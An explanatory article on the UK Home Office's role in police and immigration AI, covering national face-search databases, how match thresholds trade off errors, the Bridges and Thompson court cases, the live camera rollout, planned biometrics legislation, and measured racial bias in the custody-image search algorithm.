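# The UK Home Office and AI in policing, biometrics and facial recognition

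## What the Home Office controls and how face matching works

The Home Office is the interior ministry of the United Kingdom. It oversees policing in England and Wales, and it runs immigration control, passports and border security for the whole country. It has bought or funded much of the software that police use to identify people, and its own immigration staff use algorithms to sort applications and cases. Facial recognition, which estimates how alike two faces are, is the best known and most disputed of these tools. Police use it to look for wanted people among passers-by and to identify suspects in CCTV footage. Other algorithms rank people or places by risk, and critics raise many of the same concerns about error and discrimination in their use.

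### Who decides what

The chief constable of each of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales decides whether to use facial recognition, where to use it, and whom to look for. The Home Office does not direct police operations, but it has influence through funding, purchasing and law. It procured the algorithm that forces use to search the national collection of custody images, the photographs police take of people they arrest, whether or not they are later convicted. In January 2026 it announced 40 new vans with live facial recognition cameras and £115 million over three years for police AI, part of it for a national centre called Police.AI. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), any facial recognition algorithm that the department provides or funds for police must be independently tested for bias. The department also drafts legislation and issues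 the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice.

Two other bodies set common practice. Chief constables coordinate national decisions through the National Police Chiefs' Council. The College of Policing, the profession's standards body, writes national guidance, including rules on which categories of people a force may look for with live facial recognition.

For the newest national police database, the police are the "controllers" under data protection law, who decide why and how to use personal data, and the Home Office is the "processor", which builds and maintains the system on their instructions (Home Office, 2025). The police can therefore be responsible for a problem that the Home Office has the means to fix. For example, a chief constable is responsible for a face search, but the Home Office buys the national algorithm used for it. Immigration has no such division, because the Home Office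 writes the rules, holds the data and employs the officials who act on the results.

Oversight is split among even more bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office regulates data protection, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner oversees police biometrics and public cameras, and separate bodies inspect police forces, regulate forensic science and investigate complaints. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) acknowledges that this "patchwork" is hard to understand.

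### The national databases

Police run most face searches on the Police National Database, an intelligence system that went live in 2011. It grew out of the Bichard Inquiry, which followed the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 and recommended that forces share what they knew about people. In a parliamentary answer, *Police National Database* (2025), the policing minister Sarah Jones said it held 6.3 billion searchable records and 19.9 million images, drawn from 198 systems. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searchable custody images at about 19 million. A person arrested twice can appear twice, so neither image total is the number of people in the database. The Home Office added face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021 with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. Police now make around 25,000 searches a month.

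The Police National Computer has been the main database of criminal records since 1974. It holds arrests, charges and convictions, shows whether someone is wanted or missing, and includes records on vehicles, drivers and property. Police searched or updated it 133 million times in 2019–20, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Law Enforcement Data Programme* (2021). Its successor, the Law Enforcement Data Service, lets officers query all those categories together, including from a phone. Under the plan in the Home Office's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* of June 2026, all parts of the new service would be working during 2026. Both systems would run side by side, with data copied between them, until the old one closes.

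The new service's records on people contain no fingerprints or DNA, only reference numbers for the systems that hold them. The service will, however, widen access to driving licence photographs. Once ministers have made regulations and a code of practice, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 will allow authorised officers to consult driving licence records for any law enforcement purpose, where previously the purpose had to concern road traffic. Officers can already view a driver's photograph after searching for that driver's details. The Home Office's *LEDS* (2026) also mentions machine learning as a later addition, to help match records and perhaps to raise alerts automatically.

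Separate databases hold biometric data. IDENT1 holds police fingerprints, mainly those of people under arrest. According to a Home Office (2020) paper for civil society groups, the Immigration and Asylum Biometrics System (IABS) covers applicants for visas, asylum, residence permits and passports. The National DNA Database holds profiles from criminal cases, including those of some people who have not been convicted.

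Two other systems matter to police AI beyond face matching. Automatic number plate recognition reads vehicle registrations from cameras and gives police leads on travelling criminals, organised crime groups and terrorists, according to the Home Office's *Accounting Officer Assessment National Strategic Automatic Number Plate Recognition Platform (NSAP) programme* (2024). The Child Abuse Image Database holds material police have seized, so investigators can quickly recognise known images and concentrate on victims who have not yet been identified.

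### Plans, delays and an abandoned upgrade

IDENT1, IABS and the DNA database developed separately, and the Home Office Biometrics programme set out to move them onto shared infrastructure. The appointment letter for the programme's head, *Home Office biometrics programme* (Rycroft and Smallwood, 2022), lists the main requirements: a common matching engine, a move to cloud hosting for IDENT1 and IABS, facial matching for law enforcement, and mobile equipment for taking biometrics.

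The policy for this technology came late. In May 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Biometrics strategy and forensic services* called the government's reasons for a delay of more than four years "less than convincing". The committee's sharpest criticism was about custody images. In 2012 the High Court had ruled in the RMC case that it was unlawful to hold these photographs without distinguishing convicted people from the rest. The Home Office responded by letting unconvicted people ask for deletion, but did not make it automatic.

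The 27-page Biometrics Strategy came out a month later. It described a centralised biometric system and more facial matching at ports, and it promised to link custody images to conviction status so that deletion could become automatic (Shine, 2018, *Government to establish facial image retention oversight board*). It also announced an oversight board for facial images. Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, said the document "simply does not do justice to the critical issues involved" (Biometric Update, *UK Home Office biometrics strategy underwhelms after 6 year wait*). The Biometrics Commissioner complained that the strategy proposed no legislation, so Parliament would not decide how far police could intrude on privacy (Computer Weekly).

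The programme was also delayed. Fujitsu won a five-year, £28 million contract in 2018 to build the matching engine, but Identity Week's *Significant delays and mounting costs hamper delivery of Home Office’s Biometrics Programme* reported that even the first stage would not be finished before the contract ended and that another supplier would take it over. According to Biometric Update's *UK government finds Home Office biometrics achieves cost savings*, the programme's end date moved from September 2024 to March 2025, and its costs were £27.7 million higher than originally expected.

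The police data programme went worse. In 2016 the Home Office set out to replace both the Police National Computer and the Police National Database with a single service. By 2021 it was forecasting a five-year delay, and the National Audit Office reported that the estimated cost had risen from £671 million to £1.1 billion, including the cost of keeping the Police National Database running. The department dropped that database from the plan and relaunched the rest as the Law Enforcement Data Service. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "wasted vital time and scarce funding without making any meaningful progress", as quoted in Civil Service World's *MPs sound alarm over Home Office’s £1.1bn police IT programme*.

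A separate project to move the Police National Database to the cloud then failed too. Its planners had assumed that engineers could reuse about 80% of the existing code, but in July 2024 it emerged that the share was about 20%. Replanning put the extra cost at £26 million and the delay at 15 to 18 months, and the Home Office and its supplier could not agree on scope, testing time or who should carry the remaining risk. The department paused the work in June 2025, after spending about £35.1 million, and later left the contract without recovering any of the money. Gareth Davies, its most senior civil servant, gave this account to MPs in an April 2026 letter, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary relating to the Police National Database transformation* (2026) summarises. Davies acknowledged that the migration had not improved the database.

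The Home Office now plans to run the system in-house and spend £20.3 million on repairs that should keep it going for another five to ten years. The system has been available more than 99% of the time in recent months, but nobody has decided what will replace it. The government proposes to centralise police technology purchasing in a new National Police Service. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, will examine whether that would save money and speed up adoption. Ministers have some reason to complain of patchy uptake among 43 separate buyers, but the most expensive failures in this area were in programmes that were national from the start.

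### From a face to a possible match

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) divides face matching into three computing steps. The software finds a face in an image, converts the face's features into a numerical template, then compares this template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score.

The middle step is where machine learning comes in. Developers train a neural network on large numbers of photographs until two pictures of the same person reliably produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not. A template is typically a list of a few hundred numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a space of that many dimensions. A common measure of likeness between templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

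similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Suppliers convert such measures to their own scales, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that two pictures show the same person. A threshold of 0.6 may be stricter or looser in one company's algorithm than in another's.

Police then set a face-match threshold, and the system reports only pairs that score above it. Some live systems use 0.6. Two rates describe what follows from that choice:

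- The **true positive identification rate** is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.
- The **false positive identification rate** is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone above the threshold.

Suppose a force runs ten searches. Five are for people in the database, and the correct photographs score 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.58. The other five are for people who are not in the database, and the most similar stranger in each search scores 0.69, 0.61, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.40.

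| Threshold | Right person returned | Stranger returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.65 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 removes the two false matches but also misses two of the people the force wanted to find. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, because the scores of true and false matches overlap. A better algorithm or a sharper photograph reduces the overlap, while poor CCTV, crowds and partly covered faces increase it.

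Published error rates also depend heavily on the denominator. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned, but the ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts. Neither rate includes wanted people who walked past without an alert, since nobody knows who they were. Estimating how often this happens requires a controlled test with known faces. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran such a test on the algorithm used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It found an 89% chance of identifying someone on the list of wanted people and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert against a list of 10,000 images.

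The chance of a false match depends heavily on the size of that list. If each comparison independently has a chance *p* of a false match, a search of *N* images produces at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A rate of 1 in 6,000 across 10,000 images implies a *p* of about 1 in 60 million. At the same *p*, roughly 27% of searches of 19 million custody images would return a stranger when the person sought is not in the database. This is only an illustration, because real comparisons are not independent and the Police National Database uses a different algorithm with its own setting. But it shows why a low false match rate from a street camera cannot be assumed to hold for a national archive.

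In the last step, a person checks the possible match. The Home Office stresses that officers and trained operators, not the software, decide what to do with it. This check can catch a false match, provided the person looks critically at two faces that the software has already scored as similar, but it cannot recover a true match that scored below the threshold, because no one sees it.

### Three police uses

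**Live facial recognition** scans the faces of passers-by and immediately compares them with a watchlist. For each deployment, police load a watchlist of images of people they are looking for. If a face matches, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Otherwise, it deletes the person's biometric data immediately. The cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using the technology by March 2026.

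**Retrospective facial recognition** is used after an event. Police submit a photograph of an unknown person, called a probe image, and the system lists the most similar stored faces. The image may come from a doorbell camera or social media, for example. A trained operator reviews the list, and an investigating officer then weighs any match against the other evidence. The Home Office classes the result as intelligence, not evidence. Forces ran 252,798 of these searches in 2024.

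In **operator-initiated facial recognition**, an officer photographs someone with a phone app, usually because the person cannot or will not give a name, and checks the picture against a database. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use it, and the Metropolitan Police has been trialling it.

Live cameras process thousands of people whom police have no reason to suspect. A retrospective search compares one unknown face with images of millions of people whom police once arrested, some of whom were never convicted. The phone app checks one person, who knows about the check but may have little practical freedom to refuse.

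### The law that stands in for a statute

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of facial recognition. Forces rely on their common law powers to prevent and detect crime, within limits set by general legislation: the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and the Equality Act 2010. The Equality Act includes the public sector equality duty, which requires forces to consider how their decisions affect groups defined by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, the College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition and each force's own published policies also apply, but rank below this legislation. The Biometrics Commissioner had objected to the lack of legislation seven years before the Home Office, in December 2025, described the framework as "complicated, inflexible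 and difficult to understand" and opened a consultation on a dedicated statute and a single regulator.

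## Live facial recognition: the court cases, the national rollout and the planned law

### The trials of 2016 to 2019

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 and had run ten trials by February 2019. South Wales Police began using it in June 2017, when Cardiff hosted the Champions League final. Its system produced 2,470 alerts around the match, and 2,297 of them were wrong. The force blamed poor-quality photographs from other agencies.

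Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, researchers at the University of Essex, observed the last six London trials with the Met's agreement. Their 2019 review counted 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 after comparing the pictures and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. The reviewers could therefore verify only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%. The Met preferred to divide its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations are sound, but the 22 stops weaken the argument that a human always makes the decision, because officers had judged all 22 matches credible and were wrong about most of them.

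Fussey and Murray also warned that the police had no explicit legal authority for the trials and that a court might well find them unlawful. A case on that point was already before the High Court in Cardiff.

### Bridges: who is sought, and where

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, once near a shopping street in Cardiff on 21 December 2017 and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition on 27 March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and officers did not stop him. Both sides wanted guidance before the technology spread nationally. According to SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020), no court anywhere had considered automated facial recognition before.

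Bridges lost in the High Court in September 2019. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the judges accepted that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the system deletes the data almost at once. But they held that the police's common law powers covered the scanning, and that data protection law, the Surveillance Camera Code and the force's own policies set sufficient limits. They also found both deployments proportionate, because police had used the cameras openly, for a short time, in a small area and to find particular people.

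Eleven months later the Court of Appeal (2020) allowed his appeal on three of five grounds:

| Ground | Issue | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the use was "in accordance with the law" | Bridges |
| 2 | Whether the interference with private life was proportionate | Police |
| 3 | Whether the data protection impact assessment was adequate | Bridges |
| 4 | Whether the High Court should have ruled on the force's policy document for sensitive data | Police |
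| 5 | Whether the force had met the public sector equality duty | Bridges |

The first ground has shaped what followed. Under human rights law, a power that interferes with private life must rest on accessible, foreseeable rules that guard against arbitrary use. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One permitted watchlist category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could have covered almost anyone.

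The impact assessment failed for a related reason. The force had assumed that the cameras did not infringe privacy rights, so it never properly weighed the risks to those rights. On equality, the court found that the force had never tried to establish, either directly or through an independent check, whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court held that this did not release the force from its equality duty. It also held that having an officer review each match was not enough to meet the duty, because people make mistakes too.

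The police won on proportionality, and the court's reasoning still helps them. Bridges argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone scanned, not just on him. The judges replied that an impact of very little weight does not become weightier because many other people experience it too. Opponents of live facial recognition reject this reasoning. They argue that scanning millions of people may change what it is like to walk through a city, even if each scan barely affects the person scanned.

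*Bridges* concerned the overt use of facial recognition, as Mitchell (2020) explains in *R (Edward Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, though some summaries wrongly describe it as a case about covert surveillance. Covert surveillance has its own statute and system of authorisation, but overt facial recognition has neither, so the case depended on the force's policy documents.

The Home Office's revised Surveillance Camera Code, in force from January 2022, required forces to publish their criteria for watchlists and locations. In March 2022, the College of Policing added national guidance on who may be put on a watchlist and who must approve a deployment. Neither document gave police new powers, but both showed forces how to address the Court of Appeal's objections.

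### Thompson and Carlo: a policy that passed

In 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the Met's use of live facial recognition, brought by Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. Officers stopped him near London Bridge on 23 February 2024 after the Met's system matched him to a watchlist photograph of his brother. They questioned him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Carlo argued that the cameras discourage people from attending protests.

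They challenged the Met's policy of September 2024, which the force had adopted seven months after the stop. The judges were therefore deciding whether the later rules were good enough, and not whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations:

- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
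- in protective security operations, including major events and critical national infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a person on the watchlist is likely to be at a particular place

The claimants said that these categories still let the Met put cameras across large parts of London, especially the most crowded areas, and that officers could rely on "operational experience" to designate a hotspot. The court unanimously disagreed on 21 April. It read "operational experience" as the organisation's accumulated knowledge, used alongside crime data, and not as an officer's hunch. The policy does not use the number of passers-by as a criterion, and the Met's evidence showed that some quiet places qualify as hotspots while many busy ones do not. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and consider its effect on protest and free expression. The court held that a power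 can be broad without being arbitrary if clear rules govern its use.

The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition is unlawful in principle or that the Met's policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the public sector equality duty. They did raise the risk to ethnic minority communities, but the court was not persuaded that this made the policy unlawful. The court also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covers and how well the cameras work, because neither question was relevant to the legal test. The Met can fairly cite the judgment as proof that its rules are clear enough. The judgment is much weaker support for a claim that the court approved the scale of the scanning, because no one asked the court to rule on that.

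### How often the cameras are wrong

The equality ruling in Bridges led the Met and South Wales Police to commission the independent test that the court had found missing. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published its results for the algorithm both forces used, made by the Japanese company NEC. The algorithm's fairness depended on the face-match threshold, which police can change. At 0.60, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex. At 0.58 and 0.56, Black people were significantly more likely than others to trigger a false match.

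At the 0.60 setting, the test recorded very few false matches. With so few, it could detect a large imbalance between groups but could easily miss a moderate one.

Live results have improved enormously since the early trials. In the year to September 2025 the Met scanned about 3.1 million faces and made 962 arrests. Its ten false alerts can look negligible or merely low, depending on whose risk one is measuring:

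- **A random passer-by:** 10 false alerts ÷ 3.1 million faces ≈ 1 in 310,000
- **A person the system has flagged:** 10 false alerts ÷ 2,077 alerts ≈ 1 in 208

The first figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to worry about walking past a van, but an officer who has just received an alert should keep the second in mind, because about one alert in 200 identifies the wrong person. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to prove that the algorithm is biased, and the police do not record the ethnicity of everyone they scan, so nobody knows what share to expect. The figure is still a good reason to keep recording the ethnicity of people wrongly flagged.

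### Vans, fixed cameras and ferry ports

The Home Office has pressed ahead with expansion, supplying ten vans to seven forces in August 2025 and promising 40 more in January 2026, which would take that fleet from 10 to 50. Yet the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an £11 million investment to "triple" the number of vans available. If 40 more vans would triple the fleet, it must start at about 20. The most likely explanation is that "10 to 50" counts only vans the Home Office paid for, while "triple" includes those that the Met, South Wales and others already had.

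Opposition to live facial recognition vans has spread to new areas. In August 2026, eight groups, including Liberty, Big Brother Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to Nottinghamshire Police to oppose its planned rollout (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

The Met tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they led to 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in overall crime in the area compared with the year before, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls.

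The cameras led directly to the arrests, but they may not have caused the fall in crime, because a before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without them. Crime might have fallen across London for other reasons. Officers have to stand nearby to respond to alerts, and their presence alone could deter offenders. Some crime could have moved a few streets away. And if the Met chose Croydon after an unusually bad period, some improvement was likely anyway. A convincing study would compare Croydon with similar town centres over the same months and check whether crime rose in the surrounding streets.

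Police use the cameras for more than finding wanted people. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification rules. The other 79 stops led to no arrest of this kind, so the cameras served partly to monitor people already under legal restrictions.

Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, tested live facial recognition cameras in November 2025 on ferry passengers arriving from Ireland at Holyhead, in Wales. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* records that over the first three days, covering ten sailings, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 and produced no alerts. Staff expanded the watchlist to 4,867 for a later session that month. Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement* gives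 Home Office totals of 7,500 faces, no incorrect alerts and one arrest for the two November pilots, while *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) reports three arrests in nine days.

In October 2026 the Home Office published a facial recognition policy that covers civil immigration matters as well as crimes. According to Harkness, it would use cameras in public places and transport hubs to look for people who have overstayed visas, are due for removal or are trying to return after removal. The Home Office relies on powers it considers implied by the Immigration Act 1971, which was passed decades before the technology existed. The policy requires a specific justification for each deployment and forbids staff to act on an automated alert alone, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026).

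Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the move from criminal suspects to people suspected of administrative breaches a difference in kind. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, pointed out that the Home Office has made errors in its digital visa records and warned that a watchlist drawn from the same databases could lead officers to stop people who have every right to be in the country. An accurate camera would not prevent this, because it would correctly recognise someone who should never have been on the list. The Dispute Index notes that Computer Weekly asked the department how it finds and corrects such errors and got no reply.

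On 5 November, a day after the Guardian and Liberty reported the plans, the relevant documents disappeared from the government's website. Harkness found a new page in their place that linked to little more than the Holyhead data and operating procedures.

### The planned law

That same week the government set out how it plans to regulate these technologies. When ministers opened the consultation in December 2025, they acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about state use of biometric data but said they wanted a clearer legal framework to support adoption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the response took about 38 weeks.

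The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statute with specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies. It would also create an independent oversight body that takes over and expands the work of existing watchdogs. The main proposals are:

- **Limits on use:** The law would require police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence. The Home Office says this means using the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area.
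- **Enforcement:** The new body would monitor compliance. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology.
- **Bias testing:** Independent testers would have to check any system for discrimination by age, gender and race.
- **Codes of practice:** A statutory code would bind police. Shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate one.

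The effect of the planned law depends heavily on how its limits are worded. In a busy town centre, officers can nearly always believe that wanted people "could" be present. The Met's existing test for deployments based on specific intelligence is stricter, because it requires that a sought person is *likely* to be at a particular place. If Parliament adopts the looser wording, the statute may rule out very little that forces do now. Policing minister Sarah Jones has given chasing unpaid parking fines as an example of a use that should be banned, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, but few forces are likely to have planned to use it for that.

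The government's case rests mainly on results, and the arrest figures give it real weight. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, argued that the technology is acceptable because a police officer makes the final decision, with legal safeguards and independent oversight. The officer's decision is a less reliable protection than Basu suggests, as Thompson found at London Bridge. Ministers also point to public support. *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults. The consultation also drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the Home Office does not treat as representative.

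Campaigners agree with the government that a statute is necessary but disagree about what should happen until it passes. Big Brother Watch (2026) argued in its consultation response that the technology had spread through police forces and private companies without any specific law to govern it. Liberty, which supported Bridges in his case, has called on the government to halt the rollout until safeguards are in place. Ministers are instead going ahead with it, so by the time Parliament debates limits, forces may have 50 vans and established practices that they want to keep.

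Other critics are more concerned with what the law will cover. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants it to apply to any tool that public bodies, including tax and benefits authorities, use to identify, profile or draw inferences about people for law enforcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, called in 2025 for a single framework covering both police and private use, with an independent regulator. Page's *Two cameras, two rules* likewise argued for consistent standards in public spaces, whoever operates the camera. The November proposals partly meet these demands by including other public bodies and promising a code for business. But under two codes, a shopper could still have different protections against a shop's camera than against one in the street.

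The new body would absorb the role of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The previous government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have abolished the post, but the bill fell at the 2024 election. The post then stood empty until William Webster took it up in 2025. In February 2026, he called for "a meaningful regulatory regime" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026).

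Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, broadly supports the November plan, but the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists much that ministers have yet to explain. They have not said how officials will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a technology works and is acceptable, or how the rules will be enforced on businesses. It is also unclear which safeguards will be in the statute and which in the code of practice, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. At recent deployments, Webster saw forces working in different ways despite the national guidance. An injunction would be a serious sanction, but a regulator needs staff and inspection powers to find the breaches that would justify one.

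The government intends to put all this into its Police Reform Bill. It had not introduced the bill at the time of Webster's statement on 17 November, and no report of its introduction had appeared by early December 2026. Until the bill passes, forces will continue to rely on common law powers and their own policies.

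## Searching custody photographs: an algorithm with measured racial bias

Unlike face scans from live cameras, custody photographs stay on file for years, including those of people arrested once and never charged.

### How the photographs came to be kept

The law on DNA and fingerprints changed because of a case brought by two people from Sheffield. Police had arrested S, an 11-year-old boy, on suspicion of attempted robbery, and Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner. A court acquitted S and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but South Yorkshire Police kept the fingerprints and DNA of both. In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* that keeping the fingerprints and DNA of unconvicted people indefinitely breached their right to private life.

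Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police must now generally destroy the DNA profile and fingerprints of anyone arrested for a minor offence but not convicted. If someone is charged with a serious offence but not convicted, police may keep the material for three years and can ask a court for two more. The Act did not cover custody photographs. A year later, the Police National Database gained face search, which let police use a photograph to identify an unknown person, much as they use a fingerprint.

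The High Court had already considered custody photographs in June 2012, in the RMC and FJ case. It concerned a woman arrested after a dispute with a community support officer about cycling on a footpath, and a boy of 12 suspected of rape. Prosecutors charged neither, but the Met refused to delete their photographs. The court ruled against keeping them on much the same terms as convicted people's and gave the force months, not years, to write a new policy. The Home Office did not publish revised rules until February 2017.

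Under those rules, a person without a conviction can ask the force to delete the photograph, and the force should agree unless it has an exceptional reason to refuse. Convicted people must usually wait at least six years before asking. The person in the picture therefore has to make the request, but may not know that police still hold the photograph. Deleting DNA and fingerprints does not depend on a request in this way.

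The gap matters more as the number of searches grows. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, reported a 330% rise in a single year. In 2023–24 the Met ran 31,078 searches of the national database, compared with 5,290 by Greater Manchester Police and 1,727 by South Wales Police, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025).

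### What the laboratory measured

The Cognitec algorithm went into national use in 2021, a year after the *Bridges* ruling on checking software for bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found it returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, but also produced more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups. The Home Office commissioned an independent test in winter 2023.

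The results appear in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, dated October 2025 and published that December. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. The laboratory added these photographs to about 180,000 real custody images from the Met, which were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers with a picture in the database and 3,914 for volunteers without one.

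With no face-match threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It never confused the pair of identical twins among the volunteers. But without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns strangers, so the laboratory also measured both kinds of error at several settings:

| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate |
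|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The 2.7% average at 0.80 conceals very large differences:

| Group | False positive identification rate at 0.80 |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Black women had roughly 100 times the false match rate of White women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for White women is so low that it probably reflects a single false match, and one more would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

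At a stricter setting of 0.90, the algorithm made no false matches for any group. This setting introduced a smaller problem, because the algorithm found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White volunteers and only 87% of the Black volunteers. At 0.85, the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant.

These rates come from favourable conditions. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, and none came from CCTV. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so it contains many more strangers who could be wrongly matched. The test is strong evidence that the algorithm performs differently across groups, but it gives little indication of how often a search of a blurred doorbell image goes wrong.

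### Who bears the error

If police search for a burglar who has never been arrested, a false match harms the person whose old custody photograph comes back, because that person may become a suspect. Most false matches are people from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so a Black woman in the database faces the greatest risk when police are looking for another Black woman.

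Her risk therefore depends on whose pictures police submit as well as on the algorithm. The laboratory worked out who would come top of the list in searches for people not in the database, using a threshold of 0.70 and three different mixes of probe images:

| Group | Equal numbers from each group | In line with the census | In line with arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37% | 15% | 9% |
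| Black men | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| White men | 4% | 16% | 29% |

Black men's share of the same algorithm's false matches rises from 5% to 16% when the mix of probe images follows arrest figures instead of the census. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does. Even an unbiased algorithm would produce more errors for groups that police search for more often.

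The algorithm's bias still matters. In the arrest data the laboratory used, Black women account for about 1% of arrests but would receive 9% of the false matches. White men account for about 69% of arrests and would receive 29%.

### The threshold dispute

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now returned little of use, and the council reversed the change the following month.

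The fall sounds like a collapse in usefulness, but it mixes lost true matches with removed false ones. Here are two invented cases, each showing what 100 searches return before and after the change:

| Case | Right person returned | Only strangers returned | Total with a possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 before, 14 after | 11 before, 0 after | 56 before, 14 after |
| B | 15 before, 14 after | 41 before, 0 after | 56 before, 14 after |

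The published percentages fit both cases. In case A, police lose 31 good leads in every 100 searches, so the forces were right to complain. In case B, they lose one good lead in every 100 searches and avoid false leads from 41 of them.

The laboratory's results give some support to case B, because raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of true matches found by only about seven percentage points. But CCTV images usually score lower than the laboratory's clear photographs, so the loss in real searches could have been much greater. To find out, the police would need to count how many of the lost matches investigators had confirmed as the right person. Wilding and Boffey report no such count, and without it the council had much weaker evidence that the lower threshold was necessary than the good evidence it had that the threshold was unfair.

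Pete Fussey, who had reviewed the Met's live trials, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The council and the Home Office would not say which threshold forces now use, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. The laboratory's table shows a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial differences are large.

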